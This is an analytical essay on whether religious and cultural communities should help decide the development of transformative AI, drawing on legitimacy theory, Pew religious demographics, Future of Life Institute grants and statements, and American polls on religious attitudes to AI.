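# Religion, culture and the legitimacy of transformative AI

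## What legitimacy and public acceptance mean, and how religious the world is

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Many religious leaders, scholars and campaigners argue that nobody can legitimately develop it, or expect the world to accept it, unless religious and cultural communities have a say. They are making a moral claim about who ought to decide and a factual claim about what people will tolerate, and they usually cite the share of humanity that is religious as support. Both claims and the figure need careful examination before anyone can judge the argument.

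The term "transformative AI" comes from philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky used it in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2016 post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, to mean future AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends on the AI's consequences, and Karnofsky wanted it to cover more than superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A system that automated most office work would count even if it was worse than humans at other intellectual tasks. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, later admitted that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, and understandably so. The definition is vague, because nobody has settled how to measure a change "comparable to the industrial revolution",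 and people may recognise one only after it has happened. Still, the comparison explains why religious communities think transformative AI concerns them too. Industrialisation changed where people lived, what work they did, and how they arranged their families and their week.

A small number of companies now make the most important decisions about AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, choose what to train, which requests a model should refuse, how much to test it and when to release it. Among governments, those of the United States and China have the most influence, through their power over chips, data centres and the companies themselves, while the European Union writes rules for anyone who sells into its market. Most other governments, and practically all of the world's churches, mosques, temples and tribal councils, encounter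 the technology after others have decided what it will be.

### Rightful, believed to be rightful, or just accepted

Legitimacy in the normative sense is the rightfulness of a decision or decision-maker. In the sociological sense, it is people's belief in that rightfulness, whether or not the belief is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the sociological sense to Max Weber, who held that people grant authority because it is old, because they have faith in a leader, or because they trust that it follows the law. Weber thought this belief worth studying because it makes a social order more stable than self-interest or habit does.

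Philosophers who use "legitimacy" in the normative sense disagree about what makes a decision rightful, and their disagreement bears directly on religious communities. John Locke held that political power over people requires their consent, though consent alone is not enough. Someone who follows Locke will see a defect wherever a few people remake the lives of others without their consent. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is justified if people who follow its directives act better, by reasons they already have, than they would by relying on their own judgement. By that test, a panel of engineers who had never met an imam or a bishop could have legitimate authority over the safety of AI models, provided that its directives served the people bound by them. A defender of religious involvement will ask how the engineers could tell what serves a devout Hindu without asking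 any. That is a fair reply, but it supports consultation as a source of information rather than as a right.

David Beetham, a British political theorist, tried to bring the two senses closer together. He argued that legitimacy depends on whether power can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, including their beliefs about who may rule and for what purpose. He objected that Weber looked only at whether people believe a ruler is legitimate. Religion and culture supply many of the beliefs that a justification must draw on, so if Beetham is right, they affect legitimacy whether or not clerics have a say in decisions.

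Public acceptance is people's willingness to use, permit or tolerate a technology, whether or not they think the decision about it was rightly made. People accept things because they are convenient, because an employer insists, or because refusing seems hopeless. Buy-in is stronger than acceptance because it requires informed support from the communities affected. A town's lack of protest against a plan it has never heard of does not count as buy-in.

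Suppose a company's executives read the results of their own safety tests on a new frontier model, one of the most advanced AI systems, then keep the results private and release it. Within weeks hundreds of millions of people are using the model for homework, letters and medical questions. The release plainly has public acceptance, but it is hard to see where its legitimacy would come from on Locke's account. The people whose jobs and schools the model will change had no part in the decision, and most users have never thought about who made it.

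Now change the story. An elected parliament has passed a licensing law; a regulator holds open hearings, publishes the test results, answers the objections and approves the release on conditions. Large numbers of parents still refuse to let the model into their children's classrooms, because they do not want a machine answering questions about God. This release is about as legitimate as public decisions get, and a good part of the public does not accept it. (There is a nastier variant, in which the company announces an independent review that was a sham and the public believes it. The release then has legitimacy in the sociological sense and lacks it in the normative one, at least until somebody finds out.)

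Philosophers developed the idea of legitimacy for states, which can force people to obey. Nobody has to use a chatbot, so one might object that a product launch doesn't need legitimacy the way a law does. That objection would hold for a chess program, but it gets weaker as a technology affects more people who never signed up for it, and transformative AI would by definition affect nearly everyone. It could still be unclear who owes the public a say. Perhaps governments do, and a company owes the public only honesty and obedience to the law.

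### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists who study the European Union, where people have long complained about remote decision-makers, have asked more precisely where legitimacy comes from. Fritz Scharpf distinguished arguments based on input, meaning who takes part in a decision, from those based on output, meaning how good the results are. Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued that this leaves out what happens in between, which Schmidt called "throughput". In Schmidt's formula, input is participation by the people, output is effectiveness for the people, and throughput is governance with the people. Schmidt judges throughput by five criteria: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation.

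For the model release, input is who took part in the decision. That might be only staff and investors, or it might also include voters, through their representatives, and the communities the model will reach. Throughput covers whether the company tested competently, published what it found, answers to anyone for its mistakes and listens to outsiders before it decides. Output is how the model then affects people's lives, from cheap tutoring to fraud.

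When a company invites clergy to discuss its model, the meeting may well improve throughput legitimacy, because it makes the process more inclusive and consultative. It does little for input legitimacy unless the clergy can change or block something. Both the company and the clergy are tempted to describe a gain in throughput legitimacy as a gain in input legitimacy.

People can partly excuse limited participation in a decision if the results are good. Few ask who approved a bridge that works, for example. But the way a decision is made can also undermine trust in both the public's input and the results. Schmidt writes that "oppressive, incompetent, corrupt or biased practices" throw both input and output into question. A rigged consultation is therefore worse than a useless one, because people who discover the rigging have reason to doubt the elections behind the decision and the benefits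 claimed for it.

Scharpf adds that how much justification a decision needs depends on what is at stake for the people who have to live with it. When a decision touches vital interests or deeply held convictions, those in charge may need very powerful arguments to keep people from ignoring it, breaking the law or protesting violently. A model that sorts holiday photographs needs hardly any justification, but one that counsels the dying or teaches children what a person is touches on some of the firmest convictions of religious people, and of many people with no religion.

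### Three quarters, or 84%?

Campaigners often put the share of people who hold religious convictions at 84%. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, states on a project web page, *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, that "approximately 84%" of the world's population believes in or subscribes to a traditional religion.

The best current count is lower. Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues (2025), in *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020*, report that 75.8% of the world's people identified with a religion in 2020, while 24.2%, or 1.9 billion, identified with none. Demographers at the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, based these figures on more than 2,700 censuses, surveys and registers covering 201 countries and territories. Pew has since projected the size of these groups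 to 2070, and Newsweek's *Map shows where Muslims may outnumber Christians by 2070* (2026) sets out the projections.

| Group | Share of world population, 2020 | Projected share, 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Christians | 28.8% | 29.1% |
| Muslims | 25.6% | 35.8% |
| No religion | 24.2% | 17% |
| Hindus | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Buddhists | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Jews | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| All others | 2.2% | about 2% |

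The 84% figure comes from Pew Research Center's *The Global Religious Landscape* (2012), which estimated that 5.8 billion of the 6.9 billion people alive in 2010 were religiously affiliated. Pew later raised its estimate of the world's unaffiliated share for 2010 from 16% to 23%, almost entirely because it changed its method for China. Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why we revised our estimates for 2010* that the old figure for China drew on a mixture of questions about identity, belief and practice, which left 52% of Chinese people without a religion. The new figure uses identity alone, as Pew does elsewhere, and leaves 87% without one. China had nearly a fifth of the world's people in 2010, so this 35-point change raises the world's unaffiliated share by almost 7 points.

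The share of the world's population affiliated with a religion fell slightly between 2010 and 2020, from 76.7% to 75.8%, when measured the same way in both years. *How the global religious landscape changed from 2010 to 2020* (Susie Weldon, 2025), an article for the faith-based investment group FaithInvest, reports a much larger drop, from 84% to 75.8%, because it compares figures that were measured differently.

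The older number is not simply wrong either. Chinese surveys ask about *zongjiao*, which people generally take to mean organised religion, so someone who makes offerings to deities may sincerely answer that they have no religion. Some people may also hide their religion from the state. A campaigner who wants to count everyone with some religious life could defend a figure above 76%, but cannot offer 84% as the current share of people who identify with a religion.

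China is also why the unaffiliated share of the world's population is projected to fall. Two thirds of all people without a religion live there, and Leppert (2026), in *The Future of World Religions, 2020-2070*, notes that its shrinking population will cancel out gains by the unaffiliated in most other countries. In the United States, the share with no religion is projected to rise from 29.7% in 2020 to 41.3% in 2070. These projections rest on recent birth rates, migration and religious switching, any of which could change. Where religious people live now matters more for an argument about who decides on AI. Roughly nine in ten people outside China have a religion, on Pew's 2020 figures. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, where the share of people with a religion is slightly below the world average and far below it, respectively.

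Affiliation means only that a person identifies with a religion. Religiosity is how strongly someone believes and practises, and researchers usually measure it by attendance, prayer or the importance people give to religion in their lives. The two can differ widely. In a survey of 36 countries, Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* found that 44% of Japanese adults had a religion but 7% called religion very important to them. The share who called it very important was 97% in Bangladesh and 38% in the United States. Among Christians, it was 92% in Kenya and 12% in Sweden. In Brazil, Colombia, Peru and South Africa, at least a quarter of people with no religion also called religion very important to them.

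Some of these gaps reflect a common pattern. Pew Research Center (2025) describes work by Jörg Stolz and three co-authors, who used surveys from 111 countries and territories and found that religion generally declines from one generation to the next in a fixed order. People first go to worship less, then religion matters less to them, and finally they stop calling themselves members. A count of members will therefore include many people who would not look to a religious leader for guidance on AI or any other subject.

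Those who do look to religious leaders will hear different things from them. In *Faith meets code*, Lyndon Drake and Emmer de Albuquerque Green argue at Oxford for bringing theology into AI ethics, but they also warn that religions differ from one another as much as they differ from the secular world. The three quarters of humanity who are religious do not share a single position.

### Culture beyond religion

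Questions about prayer and the importance of religion also miss a lot. Jonathan Evans, a Pew researcher quoted in the Church Times, writes that such questions work better in some places than in others, and may be especially valuable where Judaism, Christianity or Islam predominates. Evans, whom Christian Today's *Religion, prayer most important in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America* also quotes, says that few East Asians call religion very important or pray daily, yet many take part in rituals to honour their ancestors. A survey of religious affiliation could record a family as having no religion even though it tends its ancestors' graves and may have strong views about a chatbot that imitates a dead grandmother.

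A "cultural perspective" therefore includes creed, shared customs such as those rites, language, and ideas of authority. Language shapes what people can be asked, as the trouble with *zongjiao* shows. Ideas of authority determine whether elders, elected officials, clergy or a whole assembly may speak for a community, and whether anyone may agree to something on behalf of the dead or the unborn. These ideas make consultation difficult, because a company or ministry that wants a community's view must first choose whom to ask, and that choice may itself go against the community's idea of who decides.

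To judge whether the advocates of religious involvement are right, we have to look beyond these definitions to past fights over embryos, vaccines and Indigenous land, and to what is happening now with AI. We need to ask whether including religious and cultural communities makes a decision more rightful, whether it makes people accept the decision, and what happens when those in charge leave those communities out.

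## The argument that religions should help decide AI's future

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) argues that religions should help decide what happens with AI, and it has funded work to support the idea. In describing its project on traditional religions, FLI complains that companies are racing to build powerful systems for profit, that most people get no say, and that the outlook of most of humanity is "largely absent from strategic AI discussions". It writes that people in "the halls of AI power" either reject the idea of god or treat god as something humans can create, and that they base momentous decisions on "extremely unrepresentative beliefs". Since 2024 its staff have hosted or joined meetings with Christian and Muslim leaders in Abuja, African bishops in Nairobi and Latter-day Saints in Salt Lake City, among others. Pope Leo XIV has since made a Catholic version of the argument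 in an encyclical.

The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered up to $1.5 million, in grants of $30,000 to $300,000. Applicants had to name "red lines" (uses or kinds of AI that they consider morally unacceptable), and FLI favoured projects that could show an impact within a year. Recipients may not spend the money on lobbying. FLI chose sixteen projects. In one, Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa will write a declaration on AI. In another, a network of about 350 churches from more than 120 countries will agree on red lines. Eleven of the sixteen are Christian, two are Muslim, one is Hindu, one is Jewish and one brings together African Christians and Muslims, while none is Buddhist. Christians are 29% of the world's people but run more than two thirds of the projects, though this may partly reflect who applied, since FLI accepted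 proposals only in English.

FLI let each group choose its own red lines, but it wanted projects that promote AI systems as tools, as opposed to systems "designed to replace people wholesale", and it pointed applicants to its own position on AI. A Baptist or Muslim group that expected superintelligence to be a blessing would have had little chance of a grant. The grants help religious people who already lean towards FLI's position to publicize their views, so they are poor evidence of how many religious people share those views.

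FLI also pays for a pilot in places of worship. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST)'s *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) announced work with non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle, all close to the technology industry. IST and its partner, AI and Faith, planned to write discussion guides, short videos and reading lists for pastors and imams, and to set up a "civic engagement hub" where congregants could find out where to comment on public policy. IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* gives the goals as engaging faith leaders, equipping them to teach, and educating their congregations, all of which the pilot could do without changing any decisions about AI.

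### Four arguments

FLI and its partners run together four arguments, which I'll call representation, knowledge, stability and reach.

These arguments need different evidence, and they would justify different measures: giving religions a vote, inviting them to advise, negotiating with them, or distributing leaflets in church halls.

The representation argument starts from the principle, which most democrats accept, that people should have a say in decisions that will greatly change their lives. Transformative AI will change nearly everyone's life, and about three quarters of people are religious. The people now making decisions about AI neither share religious people's convictions nor answer to them, so religious communities should have a say.

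The principle gives a Hindu nurse a say because AI will change her life, but she might use it through her vote or her union, and the principle doesn't give her temple a say. To conclude that religious institutions should have one, the argument needs a further premise, that they express concerns which elections and unions miss. This is sometimes true. A Nigerian cannot vote for the American officials who oversee OpenAI, but the Christian Council of Nigeria and the Muslim body Jama'atu Nasril Islam, whose leaders met in Abuja, can at least make themselves heard abroad. The premise is harder to defend for Americans, who can vote for those officials and most of whom have a religion.

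FLI's claim about the beliefs of those in charge also needs support, since its project page cites no survey of them. And if the problem is that decision-makers are unrepresentative, religion is only one way executives and engineers differ from the rest of humanity. They are also much richer, and very few of them farm, so a farmers' union could make nearly the same argument.

One seat for "religion" could not represent religious people in general, either. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who took part in a roundtable between faith leaders and AI companies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "religious communities see priorities differently".

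According to the knowledge argument, AI raises old questions about purpose, personhood and power, and its developers should learn from religious people, who have thought about these questions more than the developers have. FLI credits religions with long-cultivated wisdom and unmatched experience of such questions.

A tradition's age is weak evidence of its wisdom, since old traditions have taught both that slavery is lawful and that it is a sin. FLI also concedes, in its call for proposals, that clergy "remain largely under-informed and unequipped" on AI. But a rabbi who could not explain how a language model works may still know a great deal about what people do on a day when they are forbidden to work. Observant Jews have kept such a day every week for many centuries, with detailed rules about which tools they may not use. If AI takes over much of the work people are paid for, that experience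 could be more useful than another economic forecast.

One way to test the knowledge argument is to see whether religious bodies propose anything that secular ones would not. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (2026), the forum's first formal policy document on AI, reports religious leaders' warnings about warfare, the environment and human relationships, which a secular charity might also have given. Their warnings about spiritual life and religious freedom are more distinctive. So is the proposal, in an essay on Islam and AI published by FLI, that people should keep the option to say no to AI "at individual and collective levels". For example, a village might want to keep AI out of its school, and an app that lets each user decline its terms doesn't give the village that choice.

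A regulator could adopt that idea on its merits without giving any imam a vote. The knowledge argument supports listening to religious people, especially those with something new to contribute, who may not be the most senior.

The stability argument is that anyone who wants lasting rules on AI should involve religious communities, because rules that many people reject do not last. These communities are large and organised enough to make a rule fail, and they are more likely to accept one if they are consulted first.

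The stability argument rests on empirical claims that are less certain than they sound. Unpopular rules, such as taxes, can last for decades if governments enforce them well. Consultation can win opponents over, but it can also help them to organise. A rule also works only while people obey it, whereas a company has to build superintelligence only once and might not need anybody's support afterwards. The argument is therefore much more useful to people who want a lasting ban than to developers who want permission.

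An arrangement can also be stable for the wrong reasons. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the philosopher John Rawls (1997) described how Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries tolerated each other only as a *modus vivendi*, a truce that either side would have broken once it was strong enough. He contrasted this with stability "for the right reasons", which exists when people keep to an arrangement because they believe in its principles. A company that consults churches to stay out of trouble is negotiating a truce. The public may accept the company's decisions for years as a result, but that doesn't make them any more legitimate in the normative sense.

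The reach argument is the most practical of the four. Good AI policy needs an informed and organised public. Congregations meet regularly and their members often trust their leaders, so anyone who wants to inform and organise the public should work with congregations.

That may well be true, but it gives congregations no right to decide anything. A company could use the same pulpits to promote its chatbot. People who trust a pastor about marriage may not trust that pastor about software, either. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults on whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. The main answers were AI researchers at universities and non-profits, international bodies and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody. The report's summary does not list clergy among the trusted sources.

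IST wants to teach congregations about AI and also to carry their views to policymakers, but the teaching can interfere with representing them faithfully. If a pastor first learns about AI from a curriculum funded by opponents of superintelligence, some of the views that reach policymakers will be the funder's own. Any civic education runs this risk, and a good curriculum would reduce it by including the best case for building AI quickly.

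### "Strong public buy-in"

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute also released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it.

Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names three religious figures among the notable signatories: Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, and two American evangelicals, Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines unnecessary and "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Kim instead objected to racing ahead "without clear and morally informed parameters",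 which leaves room for building superintelligence within such parameters.

The statement does not define buy-in, but the accompanying poll of 2,000 adults used its own definition. The pollsters counted people as "bought in" if they thought companies should develop a technology through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. They counted people as "not bought in" if they thought nobody should ever develop it, or that it should be developed only once it is confirmed that it can be controlled and made safe. For superhuman AI, 16% counted as bought in, 64% as not bought in and 16% as ambiguous.

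Nearly half of the 64%, or 30% of all adults, wanted nobody ever to build superhuman AI, and the rest would accept it once it was safe. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to come from FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which reports that 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". That would make everyone else an opponent of the race, including people with no clear opinion and the 11% or so who were content to leave superhuman AI to normal business. The poll shows that few Americans support the present course. It doesn't show whether any religious community does, because the report breaks the answers down by party, age, sex, income and knowledge of AI, but not by religion.

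The condition returned in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that a coalition wrote the declaration over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. It repeats the call for a prohibition on superintelligence and adds that neither companies nor governments should decide alone how AI changes work and public life, since such decisions "require democratic support". The two principles that mention religion directly are that AI should not replace faith communities and that it must not restrict religious practice. Endorsers include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, the Buddhism & AI Initiative, trade unions and parents' groups. New Polity, a Catholic media organisation, and Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint initiative, also endorsed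 it, and FLI has funded work by both.

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports how 1,004 likely American voters responded to the declaration's principles. On superintelligence, 69% agreed with a prohibition until there was scientific consensus and strong public support, and 9% disagreed. The question combined a safety condition with a political one, so the result doesn't show how many of the 69% cared about public support. Responses also depend on the options offered. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that a majority preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no rules. The two results are compatible, since people can want ordinary AI deployed safely and superintelligence halted, but the AIPI result is a reason not to read the 69% as general hostility to AI.

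"Strong public buy-in" could mean several conflicting things. Suppose a country has three religious communities and a government plan for AI in schools, which everyone either supports or opposes.

| Community | Share of population | Support within the community | Supporters as a share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Whole country | 100% | | 58% |

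The government can announce that 58% of the public supports the plan. The leaders of B and C can reply that two of the three communities oppose it, by 60% to 40% and by 70% to 30%. Both statements are accurate. If the country gave each community equal weight, average support would be 50%.

Requiring a majority in every community would protect B and C, but it would let the opponents in C, who are 14% of the population, block a plan that 58% want. The supporters in B and C would lose because of the community they belong to. The result would also depend on who drew the boundaries between communities. Suppose A consists of two denominations, each of which supports the plan at 80%. If they were counted separately, two communities would support the plan and two would oppose it, although nobody had changed their mind.

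A usable definition of buy-in would have to specify which communities count, how much support each must show, what people must know about the plan before anyone asks whether they support it, and which public the term refers to. FLI polled Americans, who are about 4% of humanity, about a technology it expects to affect everyone.

### Reasons that others can accept

Even if a country settled on a definition, a critic could object that religious reasons have no place in laws that bind people of other faiths or no faith. This objection draws on the idea of public reason, best known in Rawls's version. He held that when officials use state power on fundamental questions, they should offer reasons they can sincerely expect other citizens, as free and equal people, to accept. It isn't enough for others to understand the reasons since, as Rawls pointed out, Michael Servetus could understand why John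 Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake.

Religious critics often read this as a ban. An article in Public Discourse, an American conservative journal, calls the norm "a philosophical mistake" and a political move meant to get a particular result. Ryan (2014), in *Stout, Rawls, and the idea of public reason*, answers that such critics have misunderstood Rawls, and Rawls's text supports Ryan on this point. The duty applies to judges, legislators, other officials and candidates for office. Ordinary citizens should hold officials to it, but churches, universities and newspapers may argue however they like. Even officials may give religious reasons, provided that "in due course" they add public reasons sufficient to support the same policy. Rawls thought the abolitionists and the civil rights movement met this condition, even when their language was religious.

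A legislator might support a ban on chatbots that imitate the dead only because scripture forbids consulting the dead. That gives atheists no reason to accept the ban. If she adds that companies are exploiting grieving customers, she meets Rawls's condition and can keep the scripture in her speech.

Rawls applied the same rule to secular philosophies. A minister who wanted to fund superintelligence on the grounds that intelligence is destined to fill the universe would break it, as would the legislator who relied on scripture alone. Public reason therefore partly supports FLI's argument, because it excludes the grand ambitions that FLI attributes to Silicon Valley as a basis for law. But Rawls was writing about state power, so the rule does not apply to companies, and OpenAI is free to consult any clerics it chooses.

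Rawls hoped that people with different doctrines could reach an overlapping consensus, in which each finds reasons within their own doctrine to support the same political principles. The Pro-Human AI Declaration looks something like this. An evangelical may want humans to control AI because God made them in his image, and an atheist because an uncontrolled machine might kill everyone. Neither has to accept the other's reason to support the declaration. But it may be only an alliance of convenience, which could break up if scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed both documents, described the demand for a prohibition as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", so he might then have no objection left. Moore might still object, because he called the project immoral as well as dangerous.

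In *Religion in the Public Sphere*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought Rawls asked too much of believers. Many devout people hold that faith must guide their decisions about justice, and they cannot set it aside when they discuss politics. Habermas therefore allowed citizens to argue in purely religious terms in public debate, but held that only secular reasons should count in parliaments, courts and ministries. He wanted religious and secular citizens to share the task of translating religious claims before they reach these institutions. In his view, secular citizens must be open to the possibility that a religious claim contains some truth, and help to express it in language that everyone can assess.

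Nicholas Wolterstorff, an American philosopher, opposed such a filter and would let legislators rely on religious arguments. Habermas replied that a religious majority could then use the state to impose its beliefs. He argued that majority rule becomes repression when the majority refuses to give reasons that the losing side can follow and judge by its own standards. That seems right about laws, but it leaves open how much believers lose when they translate their arguments into secular terms. Holst and Molander, in *Jürgen Habermas on Public Reason and Religion*, examine Habermas's assumption that believers carry a heavier burden than secular citizens and deserve compensation for it. Some secular citizens, such as committed utilitarians, also have to keep much of their doctrine out of parliamentary debate.

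FLI's demand for red lines translates doctrine into prohibitions that a regulator could use. This suits some teachings better than others. "No machine may decide to kill a person" needs almost no change. A Buddhist essay on FLI's website would be difficult to write as a red line, because it is about freedom of attention, which concerns how people should live with AI more than what nobody may build.

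### Who speaks for whom

Religious leaders do not always speak for their members. Kim and Moore signed both the Statement on Superintelligence and the Pro-Human AI Declaration. They also signed a joint Christian and Jewish statement at a summit in Rome, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. Their signatures are evidence of what two evangelical leaders think, but little evidence of what ordinary church members think. FLI's call for proposals listed polls of religious opinion among the work it might fund, but none of the sixteen project summaries mentions one.

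Religious leaders can answer that their job is to teach, and that a bishop doesn't need a poll to explain Church doctrine. That is a good answer, but it relies on the knowledge argument rather than the representation argument. A bishop who gives it cannot also claim to speak for a billion Catholics just because that would strengthen his case.

People without a religion can also complain that they may have nobody to speak for them if churches and mosques get a formal role. FLI might reply that secular people already run the AI companies, but an atheist nurse in Leeds has no more influence over an atheist chief executive in San Francisco than her Methodist neighbour has. Inviting humanist groups would help a little, although most people with no religion do not belong to such a group.

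Dissenters within religions may have the most to lose from giving religions a say in AI. If a company asks a community's clergy how its chatbot should answer questions about leaving the faith, and follows their advice, a seventeen-year-old with doubts will get the clergy's answer from the one source she could have consulted in private, and so be less free to explore them. Advocates of religious involvement can reduce this danger by insisting that companies also consult women, young people and reformers within each tradition, and that no religious body may limit what its members can find out. Rawls would support the second demand, because restrictions on some people's basic liberties normally cannot be justified by reasons those people could accept.

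Many Americans, including many religious ones, are wary of churches in politics. *How Americans Feel About Religion's Influence in Government and Public Life* (Rotolo and Smith, 2026) reports an April 2026 Pew survey of 3,592 adults. While 55% took a positive view of religion's influence on American life, 79% thought houses of worship should not endorse candidates, and two thirds thought they should keep out of day-to-day social and political questions.

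| Group | Churches should keep out | Churches should express views |
|---|---|---|
| White evangelical Protestants | 46% | 53% |
| Black Protestants | 55% | 45% |
| Catholics | 67% | 32% |
| White non-evangelical Protestants | 76% | 23% |
| Religiously unaffiliated | 77% | 22% |

This is a problem for the representation argument in particular. If religious people's views deserve weight, so does the view of two thirds of American Catholics that their church should stay out of such questions. Even among white evangelicals, the majority in favor of speaking out is within the margin of error. The reach argument is weaker too, because a congregation that dislikes hearing about politics in church may not welcome a civic engagement hub.

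Advocates can reasonably reply that clergy's right to speak does not depend on whether most people want to hear them, so the survey bears more on public acceptance than on normative legitimacy. They can also point out that the survey did not cover AI. A Catholic who wants the parish to keep quiet about tariffs may still want it to speak up about AI companions for children.

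## What surveys show about religion, culture and attitudes to AI

The case for giving religions a say in AI depends partly on whether religious people see AI differently from everyone else. If a devout Baptist wants the same things from AI companies as her secular neighbour, ordinary polls and elections already register her views, and her church can add little except organisation. But a poll that ignores religion will miss her concerns if they differ from her neighbour's. Few surveys ask about both religion and AI, and much of the best evidence comes from the United States.

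Religious and nonreligious people may differ in their attitudes to AI for reasons other than religion. Religious Americans are older on average than other Americans, and more of them are women and Republicans. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, found that older people, women and people with less education are less enthusiastic about AI, whatever the application. If a poll finds that churchgoers dislike AI, their age and sex may therefore explain the result. To check, researchers use regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly religion is associated with an attitude among people who are alike in age, education, politics and other measured characteristics.

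### Worried Christians who use AI

In June 2026, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. These figures come from a survey of 3,488 people with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has changed little since. Pew did not break the answers down by religion, so they serve only as a baseline.

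The age gap in concern about AI has narrowed. In 2023, 42% of adults under 30 were mainly concerned, compared with 61% of those aged 65 and over. By 2026 the figures were 55% and 59%. Party also makes little difference, at least to general worry. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were mainly concerned in June 2025. If religious Americans now proved much more worried than the rest, neither age nor party could easily explain the difference.

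Practising Christians in the US report using AI more often than American adults overall. Barna, a polling firm that specialises in American Christianity, surveyed 1,514 adults online in November 2025. Among practising Christians, 44% said they used AI often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of all adults and 29% of non-practising Christians. At work, the figures were 39% for practising Christians and 26% for all adults. In a separate survey of 442 Protestant pastors that December, 16% said they often used AI in their personal lives.

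Barna produced this research with Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches and benefits if pastors believe their congregations have already taken up AI. This is a reason to want the same result from another source, though it doesn't prove bias. Barna also overstates its precision. It gives margins of error of 2 percentage points for the adults and 2.8 for the pastors, but even perfectly random samples of those sizes would have margins of about 2.5 and 4.7. The margin for practising Christians, who are only part of the adult sample, must be wider than the margin for all adults.

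The 15-point gap between practising and non-practising Christians is probably too large to be due to chance, but Barna's published comparison does not adjust for age or education. Adjusting for education might narrow the gap, while adjusting for age might widen it, because churchgoers tend to be older and older people use AI less.

The best-known figure on Christian worry about AI comes from Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found that 61% of American Protestant churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, about half of them strongly, while 28% were not. Lifeway surveyed 1,200 people who attended services at least once a month, online from 2 to 7 September 2025. Lifeway belongs to the publishing arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, and lists no outside sponsor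 for the survey. The 61% may be somewhat high, because Lifeway asked people whether they agreed with a statement of concern, and people tend to agree with survey statements.

Concern varied more with belief than with attendance. Among churchgoers who held a set of core evangelical beliefs, such as the supreme authority of the Bible, 67% were concerned, compared with 55% of other churchgoers. Methodists were the least concerned of the denominations Lifeway singled out, at 48%. Of people who attended church four or more times a month, 26% said they were unconcerned, compared with 31% of those who attended less often.

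The Barna and Lifeway results are compatible, because a churchgoer can ask a chatbot for recipes every evening and still worry that her son will believe it over the pastor. Barna found that practising Christians mostly use AI for everyday tasks such as looking things up or improving their writing, and that only about a third had asked it for spiritual guidance or about the Bible in the past month. The surveys also covered different groups, since Lifeway included only Protestants. Even if they had surveyed the same people, as few as 5% would have to be both frequent users and worried, because 44% and 61% add up to 105%.

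The true overlap is probably much larger. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* reports that most practising Christians in the Barna surveys had this fear and used AI anyway. The general public is similar. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports Pew's finding that the share of Americans who use chatbots had risen from 33% to 49% in two years, yet only 16% expected AI to have a good effect on society. Using a chatbot is a form of public acceptance, but a poor guide to whether people approve of how companies develop AI.

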